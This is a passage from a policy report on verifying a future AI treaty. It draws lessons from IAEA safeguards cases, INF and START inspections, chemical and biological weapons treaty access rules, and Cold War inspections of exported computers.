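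The Board reported the case to the Security Council on 1 April. The Council's resolution in May called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal but imposed no penalty. North Korea suspended the withdrawal, and in 1994 it unloaded the reactor's fuel in a way that destroyed evidence of the reactor's history. It froze the plants under a deal with the United States that October, and inspectors watched the freeze until North Korea expelled them in December 2002. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. The IAEA's *Safeguards in 2025* still lists being ready to return to North Korea among the agency's aims.

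This is the clearest success for detection of the four cases. Within months of their first visit, inspectors found a contradiction using traces the operator could not remove. An AI inspectorate would have to look for contradictions in other evidence, perhaps between a company's training logs and its electricity supplier's meter readings, both of which are easier to forge than an isotope ratio.

### Syria's reactor

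Syria had declared nothing at Deir al-Zour, in its eastern desert, so inspectors had no declaration there to check. VINnews' *UN Watchdog Finds Uranium Traces at Suspected Syrian Former Nuclear Site* (2025) recounts that the reactor at the site became public knowledge only after Israeli aircraft destroyed it in 2007. Syria then leveled the ruins. The IAEA first sought access in 2008, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Gains Access to Former Syrian Nuclear Sites*. Inspectors visited once, that June, and found particles of processed uranium, which Syria blamed on Israeli missiles. Syria refused them a second visit.

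The IAEA's Board found Syria in breach in 2011 and reported it to the Security Council, which took no action. The case then made little progress for 13 years. In 2024, with Bashar al-Assad still in power, the IAEA took samples at three places connected with the reactor. The samples contained processed uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025). Some of the particles were consistent with a step in making reactor fuel.

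Proof came after Assad's government fell in December 2024. *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (Davenport, 2026) reports that the new authorities told the agency about several tons of undeclared nuclear material and let inspectors see it. By September 2026, the IAEA had established that Assad's government had concealed a reactor under construction, a fuel fabrication plant and a fuel store (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The Board closed the case on 9 September, according to *Syria no longer under UN nuclear watchdog probe* (Zappei, 2026).

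Settling the question took 19 years after the bombing. It depended on a change of government and on uranium lasting indefinitely in the ground, and a dismantled AI cluster would leave no such lasting evidence.

### Iran from 2003 to late 2026

Iran has had a comprehensive safeguards agreement since 1974. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz, and IAEA inspectors went there in February 2003. Under the old six-month rule for design information, Iran could argue that it did not yet have to declare the building. But Iran had also imported uranium and tested centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, without telling the agency.

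Environmental sampling produced evidence against Iran but also partly cleared it. Iran renovated a workshop in Tehran before inspectors could take samples, but they still found particles of highly enriched uranium there. Iran said the particles had come in on second-hand centrifuge parts. The IAEA compared the particles with samples from Pakistan, where the parts came from, and found that most were consistent with this explanation.

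The Board found Iran in non-compliance in 2005 and voted in February 2006 to report it to the Security Council. Iran responded that month by ending its voluntary use of the Additional Protocol. The Council then ordered Iran to halt certain activities and adopted a series of sanctions when it did not, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes. In 2009 the United States, Britain and France exposed a second enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow, days after Iran hurriedly told the IAEA about it.

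Under the 2015 deal, the Council suspended its sanctions, and Iran accepted limits on enrichment and much closer monitoring, including of the workshops that made centrifuges. The United States left the deal in 2018. In February 2021 Iran again stopped applying the Additional Protocol and closed the workshops to inspectors. The IAEA therefore cannot say how many centrifuges Iran has, according to its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). A gap in monitoring chip production would do similar damage to an AI agreement, because inspectors who later visited declared data centers could not tell how many chips had gone elsewhere during the gap.

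The agency also investigated past nuclear activities that Iran had not declared. In early 2019 inspectors took samples at a warehouse in Turquzabad, near Tehran, that Israel had publicly identified. Iran had already emptied it and scraped the ground, but the samples still contained uranium particles. By 2025 the IAEA had concluded that three undeclared locations were part of a structured nuclear program that Iran had run until the early 2000s. On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, this time for failing to cooperate over undeclared locations.

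On the same day, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning, and the United States joined nine days later. The agency withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation.

Before the war, Iran had accumulated an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 percent. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of this and inferred the other 8 kg from plant records. The stockpile contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. The IAEA aims to check such material every month, but when it reported to member states on 13 November 2026, it had not seen any of the stockpile for 17 months.

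Iran agreed on inspection procedures with the IAEA in Cairo in September 2025, and by November inspectors had visited many of the plants that had not been bombed, according to the IAEA (2025). On 20 November the Board passed a resolution demanding more information, and Iran canceled the Cairo agreement the same day. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the agency stopped its work once more. Inspector visits were a key component of an interim deal between the United States and Iran in June, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's sites* (2026), but Iran said that the most important sites would stay closed until a final agreement.

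As of mid-November 2026, the only Iranian plant open to inspectors since the February attack is the Bushehr power station, which they last inspected on 12–15 September, according to Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) found that the IAEA still does not know exactly where the Isfahan enrichment plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, so the plant's declaration helps inspectors little more than if it had not been declared.

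Satellites cover only part of the gap. In February 2026 the IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic in commercial satellite images of the tunnel entrance at Isfahan, where Iran had stored some of its most highly enriched uranium, but it could not tell from the images what the vehicles were carrying. Inspectors looking at satellite images of a data center might likewise see trucks and cooling towers but not what its computers were running.

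Iran's case for refusing has some force. It told the IAEA that normal inspections are impossible while the American president publicly threatens to bomb its nuclear sites. Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, said that blaming Iran for the break in monitoring reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report from the state broadcaster Press TV. Iran also objected to an American offer of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear program and asked the IAEA to protect what it learns. An inspector's report on which tunnels survived would be useful to anyone planning another attack.

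Of the 22 facilities Iran has declared, the IAEA counts 13 that the June 2025 attacks left untouched. Iran has shut inspectors out of ten of these, all except the three at Bushehr. Damage and danger explain these closures less well than they explain the closure of the bombed plants. Iran had also restricted access in 2006 and 2021, when it was not being bombed.

### Failures of detection

The table separates how long each program stayed hidden from how long the Board then took to rule on it. The starting dates are approximate.

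| State | Hidden work began | Exposed | What exposed it | First Board finding of non-compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Early 1980s | 1991 | Defeat in war, defectors and special inspections | 1991 |
| North Korea | 1989 or earlier | 1992 | IAEA samples | 1993 |
| Iran | Mid-1980s | 2002 | Exiled opposition group | 2005 |
| Syria | About 2001 | 2007 | Israeli intelligence and bombing | 2011 |

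North Korea was the only state where the IAEA's own routine work first exposed the violation. In the other three, the first solid information came from outside the agency. Inspectors then did well at confirming it and filling in the details, sometimes years later and after a cleanup. An AI inspectorate should expect to need outside tips at least as much.

The inspectorate has to receive such tips without becoming an arm of any state's intelligence service. The UNSCOM affair suggests that intelligence services should be able to give the inspectorate information but not receive its raw findings in return. Paying inspectors from the inspectorate's own budget also helps, although an inspector can still work for an intelligence service as well. A state that believes inspectors are choosing bombing targets has a reason to exclude them whether or not it is cheating. India and Pakistan, which do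 not inspect each other, exchange lists of their nuclear sites every January under an agreement not to attack those sites. Rival states that declare their data centers could likewise agree not to attack them.

We can't calculate a detection rate from these cases because we don't know how many other states cheated without being caught. The world eventually caught every cheater if the four resisting states were the only ones, but only 40 percent if six others cheated unnoticed. A state that considered a secret program and dropped the idea for fear of inspectors leaves no record, so successful deterrence looks the same as a lack of interest. The sample is also skewed toward large programs that led to wars and public inquiries.

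In 2004, while preparing its first declaration under the Additional Protocol, South Korea disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched about 200 milligrams of uranium. The protocol's wider reporting requirements seem to have prompted the disclosure without any confrontation. No state is known to have removed a significant quantity of nuclear material from a declared plant while inspectors had their normal access, though Iraq was trying to in 1990. This may be because inspecting declared plants deters diversion, or because violators find it easier to build elsewhere. Both would be reasons to keep inspecting declared sites, and the second would also be a reason to spend heavily on finding undeclared ones.

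### Failures of response

Inspectors had shown that North Korea's declaration was false 13 years before its first nuclear test, so poor detection does not explain how it got the bomb. In Syria, bombing destroyed the reactor before the IAEA knew enough to act, and Assad faced few consequences for refusing to explain it because the Security Council later stayed silent. Iran's hidden work was a detection failure until 2002, but since then governments have known about most of the main plants and have disagreed over what to do.

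Refusing access let both North Korea and Syria keep the disputed sites closed. Refusal raises suspicion, but a state with something to hide may well prefer suspicion to proof. This supports the proposal by Baker and colleagues to treat refusal as a presumed violation in an AI agreement. Extending that presumption to incomplete records would be riskier, as Iraq shows. In 1991 it secretly destroyed many of its banned weapons and kept poor records, so a decade later it could not prove that they were gone, and other governments took the gaps in its accounts as evidence that it still had them.

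Pressure can also reduce what inspectors see. Iran cut access after the Board voted to report it to the Council in 2006, and it canceled the Cairo agreement on the day of the Board's resolution in 2025. North Korea tried to leave the treaty. Force has had mixed effects on monitoring. Iraq's defeat opened the whole country to inspectors, but the attacks on Iran wrecked enrichment plants and left the agency unable to locate uranium it had been measuring until the week of the attacks.

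When the IAEA finds a violation, states with other interests decide how to respond. On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, 15 months after finding it in non-compliance. Russia and China voted against, and because both can veto a Council resolution, the Arms Control Association considers action unlikely. The problem is worse for an AI agreement between the United States and China, since each could veto any Council measure against itself. The agreement would have to specify consequences for a violation that either country could impose without the other's vote.

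## Access rights and inspectors in other arms control treaties

Nuclear safeguards are only one way to organize inspections. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) compares 99 verification mechanisms from 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. A mechanism is one agreed way of checking compliance, such as a type of inspection, so a treaty can contain several. The data came from the Alva Myrdal Centre, which studies nuclear disarmament at Uppsala University in Sweden.

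Who inspects depends mostly on how many states have joined the treaty. In treaties between two states, the states inspect each other under 95 percent of the mechanisms. In larger treaties, an international institution carries out 47 percent of the mechanisms. A treaty with 190 members has almost 18,000 pairs of members, far too many to arrange separate inspections for each pair. A neutral inspectorate's findings are also harder to dismiss as political. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues also report that institutions carry out 9 of the 13 mechanisms for challenging a suspected violation, although they run only 21 percent of all mechanisms.

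Institutions also use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. The IAEA uses cameras and seals, and the organization for the nuclear test ban treaty has a network of 337 facilities, many of which monitor for explosions. Andersson Sundén and colleagues take this as a model for AI, with continuous monitoring of computing power first and inspectors as a backup.

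By contrast, in the treaties that Andersson Sundén and colleagues reviewed, all ten clauses that protect national technical means, by forbidding a state to interfere with another's satellites and sensors, come from bilateral treaties. So do all seven bans on concealment. But the 1990 treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe, which 22 states signed, contained both a non-interference clause and a ban on concealment, so they are mistaken to conclude that protecting such monitoring in a multilateral AI treaty would be new.

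The sample is small, too. Chennery and colleagues count 61 bilateral mechanisms, which leaves only 38 multilateral ones, and reclassifying five of those could move the 47 percent to 34 or 61. The two teams also disagree about whether the 99 mechanisms come from 31 treaties or 33. Mechanisms from the same treaty are not independent evidence, since the same negotiators wrote them. The data also cover only treaties that provide for verification. In a wider study of 128 agreements, the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) found no oversight for 40 percent of the weapons those agreements regulate. The figures are a fair guide to what negotiators have accepted, but they don't measure how well the mechanisms worked.

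### The proposed AI inspectorate and its staff

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new AI organization with three layers. A monitoring network would collect electricity-grid data, chip export records, cloud-use patterns and data volunteered by companies. Inspectors would visit the largest facilities routinely and make extra visits after an anomaly or a request from a member state. A sufficiently unusual reading would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no government would have to accuse another.

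The automatic trigger is the most original part of the proposal and the hardest to set. If the network checked 1,000 data centers every month and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the readings, it would order 120 challenge inspections of innocent sites a year. A looser trigger would reduce false alarms but give a violator more room to stay below it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest copying the architecture of the test ban organization, but its treaty is not in force, so it has never carried out a real on-site inspection and offers no experience with setting such a trigger.

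They also warn that an AI inspectorate would struggle to hire. Inspectors at the IAEA and at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also loses experienced staff because it limits their service to seven years.

Inspectors' salaries look manageable. Paying 100 inspectors $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year, about a third of the IAEA's regular safeguards budget, and much of the work, such as counting chips and checking seals, doesn't require a frontier engineer. Divided loyalty seems a worse problem, because an inspector who expects to return to industry may be inspecting a future employer or that employer's main competitor. Secrecy rules that still apply after inspectors leave the job, like those in the 1987 US-Soviet missile treaty, would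 help, but they are hard to enforce when the secret is an idea the inspector remembers.

### Resident inspectors at the factory gate

The 1987 INF Treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. Under the treaty, the two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987). Each side declared its missiles, launchers and bases and updated the figures every six months. Inspectors checked the declared bases in the first three months. After that, each side could make 20 short-notice visits a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five, and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all.

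Neither side could inspect a place the other had never declared. For those places they relied on satellites, and the treaty prohibited interfering with satellites or hiding things from them. For the first three years, each side could also choose one of the other's bases for permitted long-range mobile missiles and ask for the roofs of its missile shelters to be opened. The host had six hours to roll the missiles out and had to leave them in view until twelve hours after the request.

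The most difficult site was a factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, that assembled a permitted missile, the SS-25. One of the SS-25's stages looked from the outside like part of the banned SS-20, and satellite images could not show which missile was in a closed railcar. So American inspectors lived beside the plant for thirteen years and checked what came out, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah.

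The inspection protocol, in the copy kept by the Federation of American Scientists, allowed up to 30 inspectors to live at each plant. All large shipments had to leave through one gate, with sensors on no more than two other exits. Inspectors could weigh and measure every vehicle without entering the factory. If a vehicle was too small or too light to hold a banned missile, they let it go. If it was large and heavy enough but supposedly carried none, the host had to demonstrate that. If it did carry a missile, inspectors could measure and X-ray the canister, and eight times a year they could have one opened and look inside.

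Even this narrow arrangement caused a dispute over secrets. In early 1990 the Soviet side objected that CargoScan, the American machine for imaging railcars, might reveal other information. The two governments agreed on technical and operating changes that still let the machine do its job, and it was in use by the end of March, according to an official history on the Federation of American Scientists' site.

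The plant in Utah belonged to a private company, Hercules, which had not signed any treaty. According to another chapter hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, the general in charge of American inspections promised that escorts would stay with the Soviet inspectors "to make sure they do what they have to, but no more." He also praised Hercules for its cooperation "after a difficult start". AI companies would probably need similar persuasion, backed by law.

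Gate inspection works for missiles because they are big and have to leave by road or rail. AI chips are countable but fit in a pocket, so inspectors at a chip factory would have to check serial numbers and production records as well as trucks. Gate inspection would be even less useful at a data center, because inspectors could see hardware coming and going but not a finished model being sent out over a network.

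*Implementing the INF-Treaty* explains that many of the missiles covered by the treaty were in third countries, so the United States and the Soviet Union needed those countries' consent before inspectors could enter. American and Chinese companies also run data centers abroad, so an AI agreement between the United States and China would need similar agreements with the countries that host the data centers.

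### Short-notice visits to missile bases

The START I treaty, signed in 1991, extended inspection to the long-range missiles on which both sides' deterrence depended. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* lists twelve types of inspection. Each side could make 15 visits a year to update data or check suspect sites, and 10 to check the number of warheads on particular missiles. The two sides agreed on the list of suspect sites in advance, so inspectors still had no right to go wherever they liked.

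Under the U.S. Department of State's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, the inspecting side announced a team at least 16 hours before it landed, without naming the site it would inspect. For most short-notice visits, it named the site between 4 and 24 hours after the team arrived. Under the INF Treaty, the host then had nine hours to take the inspectors there. Every base therefore knew that a team was coming, but the one chosen had less than a day to hide anything after it was named.

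Naming the inspection site late gives less protection in AI than it does with missiles. Hiding missiles at every base at once would be a huge and visible operation, so warning the whole country that inspectors are coming does little harm. But a government could order all its data centers to pause forbidden training within minutes, so late naming would help inspectors count chips more than it would help them learn about workloads.

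Under START I, a state could reject a visiting inspector only for a serious reason, such as a criminal charge or an earlier expulsion, but it could reject a resident monitor for any reason. This was because residents stayed longer, moved more freely and had more opportunity to spy. Anyone posted permanently at an AI data center would raise an even greater concern about spying because of what they could steal.

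Washington and Moscow accepted broader inspection rights as they got used to inspections. START assigned each type of missile a standard number of warheads. Its successor, New START, limited the warheads actually deployed and let inspectors check them, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Anderson and McDonald (2017), in *Deter and Downsize*, credit decades of practice, which taught both militaries how to admit inspectors without exposing everything else. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones, and recommends starting with an incomplete AI system that states can later tighten. That advice is sensible, though the end of the Cold War must also have made Moscow and Washington more willing to accept inspectors.

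Baker also counts no known major detection failure under the INF, START I and New START systems. This record is weaker evidence for inspections than it sounds. American intelligence discovered the best-known serious violation of the INF Treaty, Russia's secret development of a banned cruise missile, years after the right to inspect lapsed in 2001.

New START shows how quickly good access can be lost. The two sides made 18 visits a year before the pandemic interrupted them, and Russia halted access in 2023, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*. Evidence about compliance became less precise in the treaty's last years. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024. The treaty expired in February 2026. Russia offered to keep to the limits for another year,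 but without verification.

In another Uppsala project, *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on features such as the number of mechanisms, depth of access and automatic triggers. START I scored highest at 58.69, followed by New START at 56.84 and the INF Treaty at 53.74. They attribute the high scores to symmetry between two equal rivals, who could each demand strict rules but had to accept the same in return. That explanation fits the history. However, the scores depend on weights that the team chose, and New START's score is based on its text, so it does not reflect the absence of inspections in the treaty's final years.

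### Chemical plants and challenge inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a closer parallel to AI in one respect, because it regulates a large private industry. Many ingredients of chemical weapons are dual-use; thiodiglycol, for example, goes into both mustard gas and ballpoint ink. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the difference between chemical weapons and AI when they contrast the nerve agent sarin, which has no civilian use, with chips that can train either medical models or cyberweapons.

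The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three lists, or schedules, by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. States declare the plants that make or use more than set amounts, and the OPCW's inspectors visit a selection to check the declarations and look for undeclared production of the most dangerous chemicals. Before these routine inspections, plants handling Schedule 2 chemicals get at least 48 hours' notice, and those handling Schedule 3 or other relevant chemicals get 120 hours.

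The Chemical Weapons Convention allows challenge inspections to cover what members leave out of their declarations. Any member can request one anywhere in another member's territory, whether or not the site has been declared. Gade (2013), a former chief inspector at the OPCW, calls this the convention's most significant provision. Writers on nanotechnology weapons have proposed adopting it.

The accuser sends the request to the OPCW's director-general and its 41-member Executive Council, naming the site, the suspected violation and the information behind the suspicion. The Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection as "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope" of the convention. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) explains that this is unlikely because it takes 31 votes. The accuser and the accused may not take part in the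 decision, but the threshold stays at 31, so their absence makes the inspection harder to stop. The inspection also proceeds if the Council fails to meet in time.

The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* gives the rest of the timetable. The inspected state learns the location at least 12 hours before the team lands. Within 12 hours of the landing, it must start recording every vehicle that leaves the site, and within 36 hours it must bring the team to the edge of the site. If it disagrees with the boundary drawn by the requesting state, it can propose a larger one and negotiate for up to 72 more hours. Inspectors must get inside within 108 hours of landing and then have 84 hours to finish, unless the inspected state agrees to an extension. No inspector may be a citizen of either state, but the requesting state can send an observer.

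With the minimum notice, a host that uses every delay can keep inspectors out of an undeclared site for 120 hours and out of a declared chemical plant for about 39 hours. The IAEA normally has to give only 24 hours' notice for complementary access.

Inspectors at the boundary are supposed to stop anyone from removing evidence during the wait. They can take samples and inspect departing trucks, but they may not search people or personal cars. Tucker describes a trial at a chemical plant during a change of shift, when dozens of vehicles left together and the inspectors could only concentrate on tankers and trucks carrying drums. A drive holding a model or a training log is much easier to fit in a car than a drum is.

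### What managed access hides

Once inspectors are inside, the two sides negotiate what they may see. The host can cover equipment, log off computers, offer a random choice of buildings, and restrict chemical analysis to showing only whether listed chemicals or their breakdown products are present. In exceptional cases, it can admit only one inspector to a room.

A host that withholds full access must make every reasonable effort to answer the suspicion in another way, perhaps by lifting part of a cover or letting inspectors look in from the doorway. It may not use secrecy to conceal a violation. Britain tested managed access in trial inspections of its own government sites, and its officials concluded that they could offer some form of access to any building, however sensitive. This success influenced nuclear inspection. In the early 1990s, an IAEA advisory group recommended borrowing from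 the chemical weapons rules, including managed access, as Gualtieri and colleagues describe.

The trials also showed how easily secrecy can weaken the evidence. The OPCW's software for hiding irrelevant results has five levels, and Tucker reports that using it seriously reduces the value of sampling. The OPCW secretariat estimated that a team could collect and analyze at most seven samples on site during a challenge inspection. During a British exercise, the person playing the accuser's observer had a list of secrets to collect, so the hosts shut the observer in a small room, and the observer called a press conference.

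Managed access suits a chemical plant because inspectors are looking for a banned substance, and covering a control panel does not hide the substance in a pipe. In a data center, the evidence inspectors need is inside the computers, so logging them off, a standard protection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, would hide the evidence along with the secrets. Inspectors there would need something like the convention's restricted chemical analysis: a trusted instrument that reports only the answer to one question about the workload.

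The OPCW's staffing is a cautionary example. In 2002 it did not recruit experts in examining computers, so its teams could study hard disks only as far as their general knowledge allowed. It was also short of interpreters. During an exercise in Brazil, some inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood about three-quarters of what they heard.

### Why nobody has requested a challenge inspection

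No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, except as an exercise, even though states have suspected each other of violations. By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the convention, and Cuba had accused the United States. After Syria joined in 2013, other governments doubted its declaration for years, but they left the matter to an OPCW team that questioned Syrian officials and visited sites with Syria's cooperation.

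Tucker attributes governments' reluctance to request inspections to politics, the need to protect intelligence sources, and fear that the accused state will demand an inspection in return. An accuser has to explain its suspicion, which may reveal a spy or a satellite's abilities. It may well gain nothing from the inspection, and an ambiguous report helps the state it accused. The workshop's organizers thought inspectors were unlikely to find chemical-filled munitions and would more probably find a pattern of discrepancies.

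Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that states hesitate to request a challenge inspection when the suspect has a powerful protector. The protector cannot veto the inspection, so states must be deterred either by diplomatic pressure or by the expectation that nothing will happen afterward. Either deterrent would apply strongly to AI, because the main suspects would be great powers themselves.

The unused right may still deter some violators, since they cannot be sure it will stay unused. But an AI agreement should also let inspectors visit an undeclared site without a government first making an accusation. IAEA staff can start complementary access themselves and routinely do so. That seems better than a fully automatic trigger, because a person can dismiss an obviously false alarm.

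In the United States, if the owner of a private site refuses entry, the government must obtain a criminal warrant stating where inspectors want to go and why. It needs a separate warrant for each owner who refuses. At large data centers, one company often owns the building and another owns the chips, so obtaining warrants could take up much of a short notice period.

### A biological treaty without inspectors

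The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectorate. A member that suspects a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation. The table compares these provisions with the stronger rights in other treaties.

| Access right | Trigger | Notice | Reach | Who can refuse |
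|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF factory gate | None; continuous | None | Large shipments leaving one factory | Nobody |
| START I short-notice visit | Other party's choice, within a quota | 16 hours before landing; site named 4–24 hours after, for most types | Declared sites and an agreed list of suspect sites | Nobody |
| Chemical routine inspection | OPCW selection | 48 or 120 hours for most industry | Declared plants | Nobody |
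| Chemical challenge inspection | Another member's request | 12 hours before landing; entry up to 108 hours after | Any place | 31 of 41 Council members; host can limit access |
| Biological complaint | A member's complaint | None set | Whatever the Security Council orders | Any permanent member |

With no inspectors to check on it, the Soviet Union signed the convention and then ran an enormous secret weapons program, partly inside institutes that also did civilian work. From 1995 to 2001, members negotiated a protocol to add an inspectorate. The draft would have required declarations from certain laboratories and production plants, random visits to some of them, and investigations of suspected violations. On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, and the negotiations collapsed.

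One American objection was the risk to commercial secrets. Drug companies feared that visitors would learn how they grew and purified their products. They had special reason to worry about samples, because a swab might pick up the living strain that makes a drug, which a competitor could then grow. Few industrial secrets can be copied this way, although a trained AI model comes close.

The United States also argued that the protocol would not catch violators. A vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use the same fermentation tanks, and a violator can destroy its stocks and regrow them from a vial, so inspectors cannot look for missing material as they would for eight kilograms of plutonium. Defensive research makes violations even harder to identify, because scientists who want to protect people from a germ may have to study how an enemy would spread it. In September 2001 *The New York Times*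 reported that American agencies had secretly built a small germ plant from commercial equipment and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. The government described the work as defensive, but an inspector who found the same equipment in another country might well have called it a violation.

Supporters of the protocol, including Britain and other European states, accepted that visits would not prove compliance. They thought that declarations and the risk of an awkward visit would make cheating harder. This more modest standard is roughly the one arms control normally uses. The American objection was a stronger argument against a regime that promised certainty than against having any inspectors at all. AI companies face a similar ambiguity when they test whether a model can plan a cyberattack, and an agreement would need to define in advance which dangerous-looking work counts as safety testing.

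The complaint procedure has done little to fill the gap. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of running weapons laboratories in Ukraine and asked the Security Council to investigate. Only Russia and China voted in favor, three members voted against, and ten abstained. Russia remained free to repeat the charge, which inspectors with an agreed right of entry might have tested.

In December 2022 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group on strengthening it, including on verification, and hoped the group would finish by the end of 2025. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. In September 2026 Wan and colleagues still scored the convention at only 18.82, because it has no verification protocol. Software might help analysts notice odd purchases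 or publications, but inspectors would still need permission to enter laboratories.

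## Inspections of exported computers

Governments have already inspected computers in other countries as a condition of sale. This began by the early 1970s, when Western companies wanted to sell large machines to the Soviet Union. In 1971 the United States dropped its objection to a British sale of two computers, worth over £5 million, to a Soviet physics institute. According to Hansard (1971), the record of the British Parliament, the prime minister said the contract would restrict the computers to peaceful uses.

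### IBM's computers for Intourist

A few years later, IBM wanted to sell a reservation system to Intourist, the Soviet state travel agency. The system had two linked computers, 48 disk drives and 187 terminals. Officials from five American agencies studied how the Soviet Union might divert it to military work, and an assistant secretary of defense sent their report to the secretary of commerce (Ellsworth, 1975, *Letter to Honorable Rogers C. B. Morton from Robert Ellsworth*).

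The main problem was spare capacity. A reservation system needs enough computing power to respond quickly at the busiest moment of the day, so some of that power is unused the rest of the time. The second computer was partly a backup, and the officials thought Intourist could secretly use it with little chance that an outside observer would notice. Data centers that run AI models for the public also need extra capacity for busy hours.

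The officials first looked for a way to modify the hardware. Weapons calculations need floating-point arithmetic, which handles very large and very small numbers, but hotel bookings do not. IBM could disable it for about $50,000. But the feature came on a small disk supplied with every computer in the series, so Soviet engineers could restore it with a copy of the disk and a slight change to the wiring. Slowing the arithmetic down would have required software changes costing about $3 million. These estimates came from IBM, which wanted the sale, but the officials accepted that no practical modification would work.

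They relied on people and records instead. IBM staff would stay at Intourist for at least three years, and longer if the system was not yet spending 75 percent of its time on Intourist's work. They could enter the computer rooms at any time and read the documentation for every program. Each month Intourist would send the American embassy a breakdown of each computer's time into categories such as bookings, maintenance and idling. The figures would come from IBM's accounting software, and an IBM employee would countersign them.

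If the US government judged that more than 25 percent of the running time was inadequately explained, Intourist would have to provide more information, and IBM might have to watch more closely. As a last resort, the government could make IBM withdraw its staff and stop all support. This was a serious threat because, after the first year, IBM would keep no more than four months of spare parts on site.

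An allowance of 25 percent would be far too large for AI. At a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents running at 40 percent efficiency, a quarter of a month's computation is about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice a training cap of 10²⁵ FLOP.

The officials thought these conditions could be reasonably effective against large military diversions. They found no safeguard against the KGB, the Soviet security service, using the booking records to follow travelers. Intourist used the same records to assign hotel rooms, and accounts of computer time cannot distinguish between two purposes that need the same computation.

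They also warned that each new sale made it more likely that some diversion would go unnoticed. If each installation independently had a 5 percent chance of an undetected diversion, the chance of at least one among 20 installations would be 64 percent. Ellsworth had serious doubts about approving the sale. His papers record what the officials proposed, so they are evidence about the design but not about how well resident staff performed. IBM's employees would have known the machines better than any government inspector, but they would have been reporting on their employer's customer.

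### India's supercomputers

In 1986 India wanted American supercomputers to forecast the monsoon. Officials in Washington worried that India would use them to design weapons or let the Soviet Union study them. The United States asked for Americans to operate the computer and for the right to make surprise inspections. India objected that both demands infringed its sovereignty, and the United States reportedly gave them up, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*.

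President Reagan still made the sale depend on an agreed set of safeguards, as he told Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi in a letter held by the National Security Archive. The two governments signed an agreement in October 1987. India got a Cray XMP-14, but the United States refused to release the larger XMP-24, according to the record of India's upper house, the Rajya Sabha (1987). The computer went to a weather center in New Delhi, where it stayed under direct American security until 1994 (Martin and Raghuram, *Fray over Cray*, 1996).

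In 1992 the *Times of India* reported that the center had turned away engineers who wanted to run calculations for a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles. *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach 1993) reports that Cray cited this as proof that safeguards worked. The refusal is some evidence that limits on users had an effect, but these engineers had asked for permission, which someone planning a secret diversion would not do.

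By then a second sale was failing. Cray had built a $10 million computer for a research institute in Bangalore, but American officials argued for two years about how to safeguard it, and India pulled out in December 1992. Meanwhile, India had spent about as much developing its own supercomputer, the Param, by linking up to 256 small, widely available computers. The latest version was 28 times as powerful as the undelivered Cray, and India could use it for nuclear work without restriction. Gary Milhollin, who campaigned against such exports, thought India's need to build its own computer vindicated the policy, while Cray thought the government had created a competitor. The conditions of sale applied only to computers that India bought, but a treaty could have covered the Param as well.

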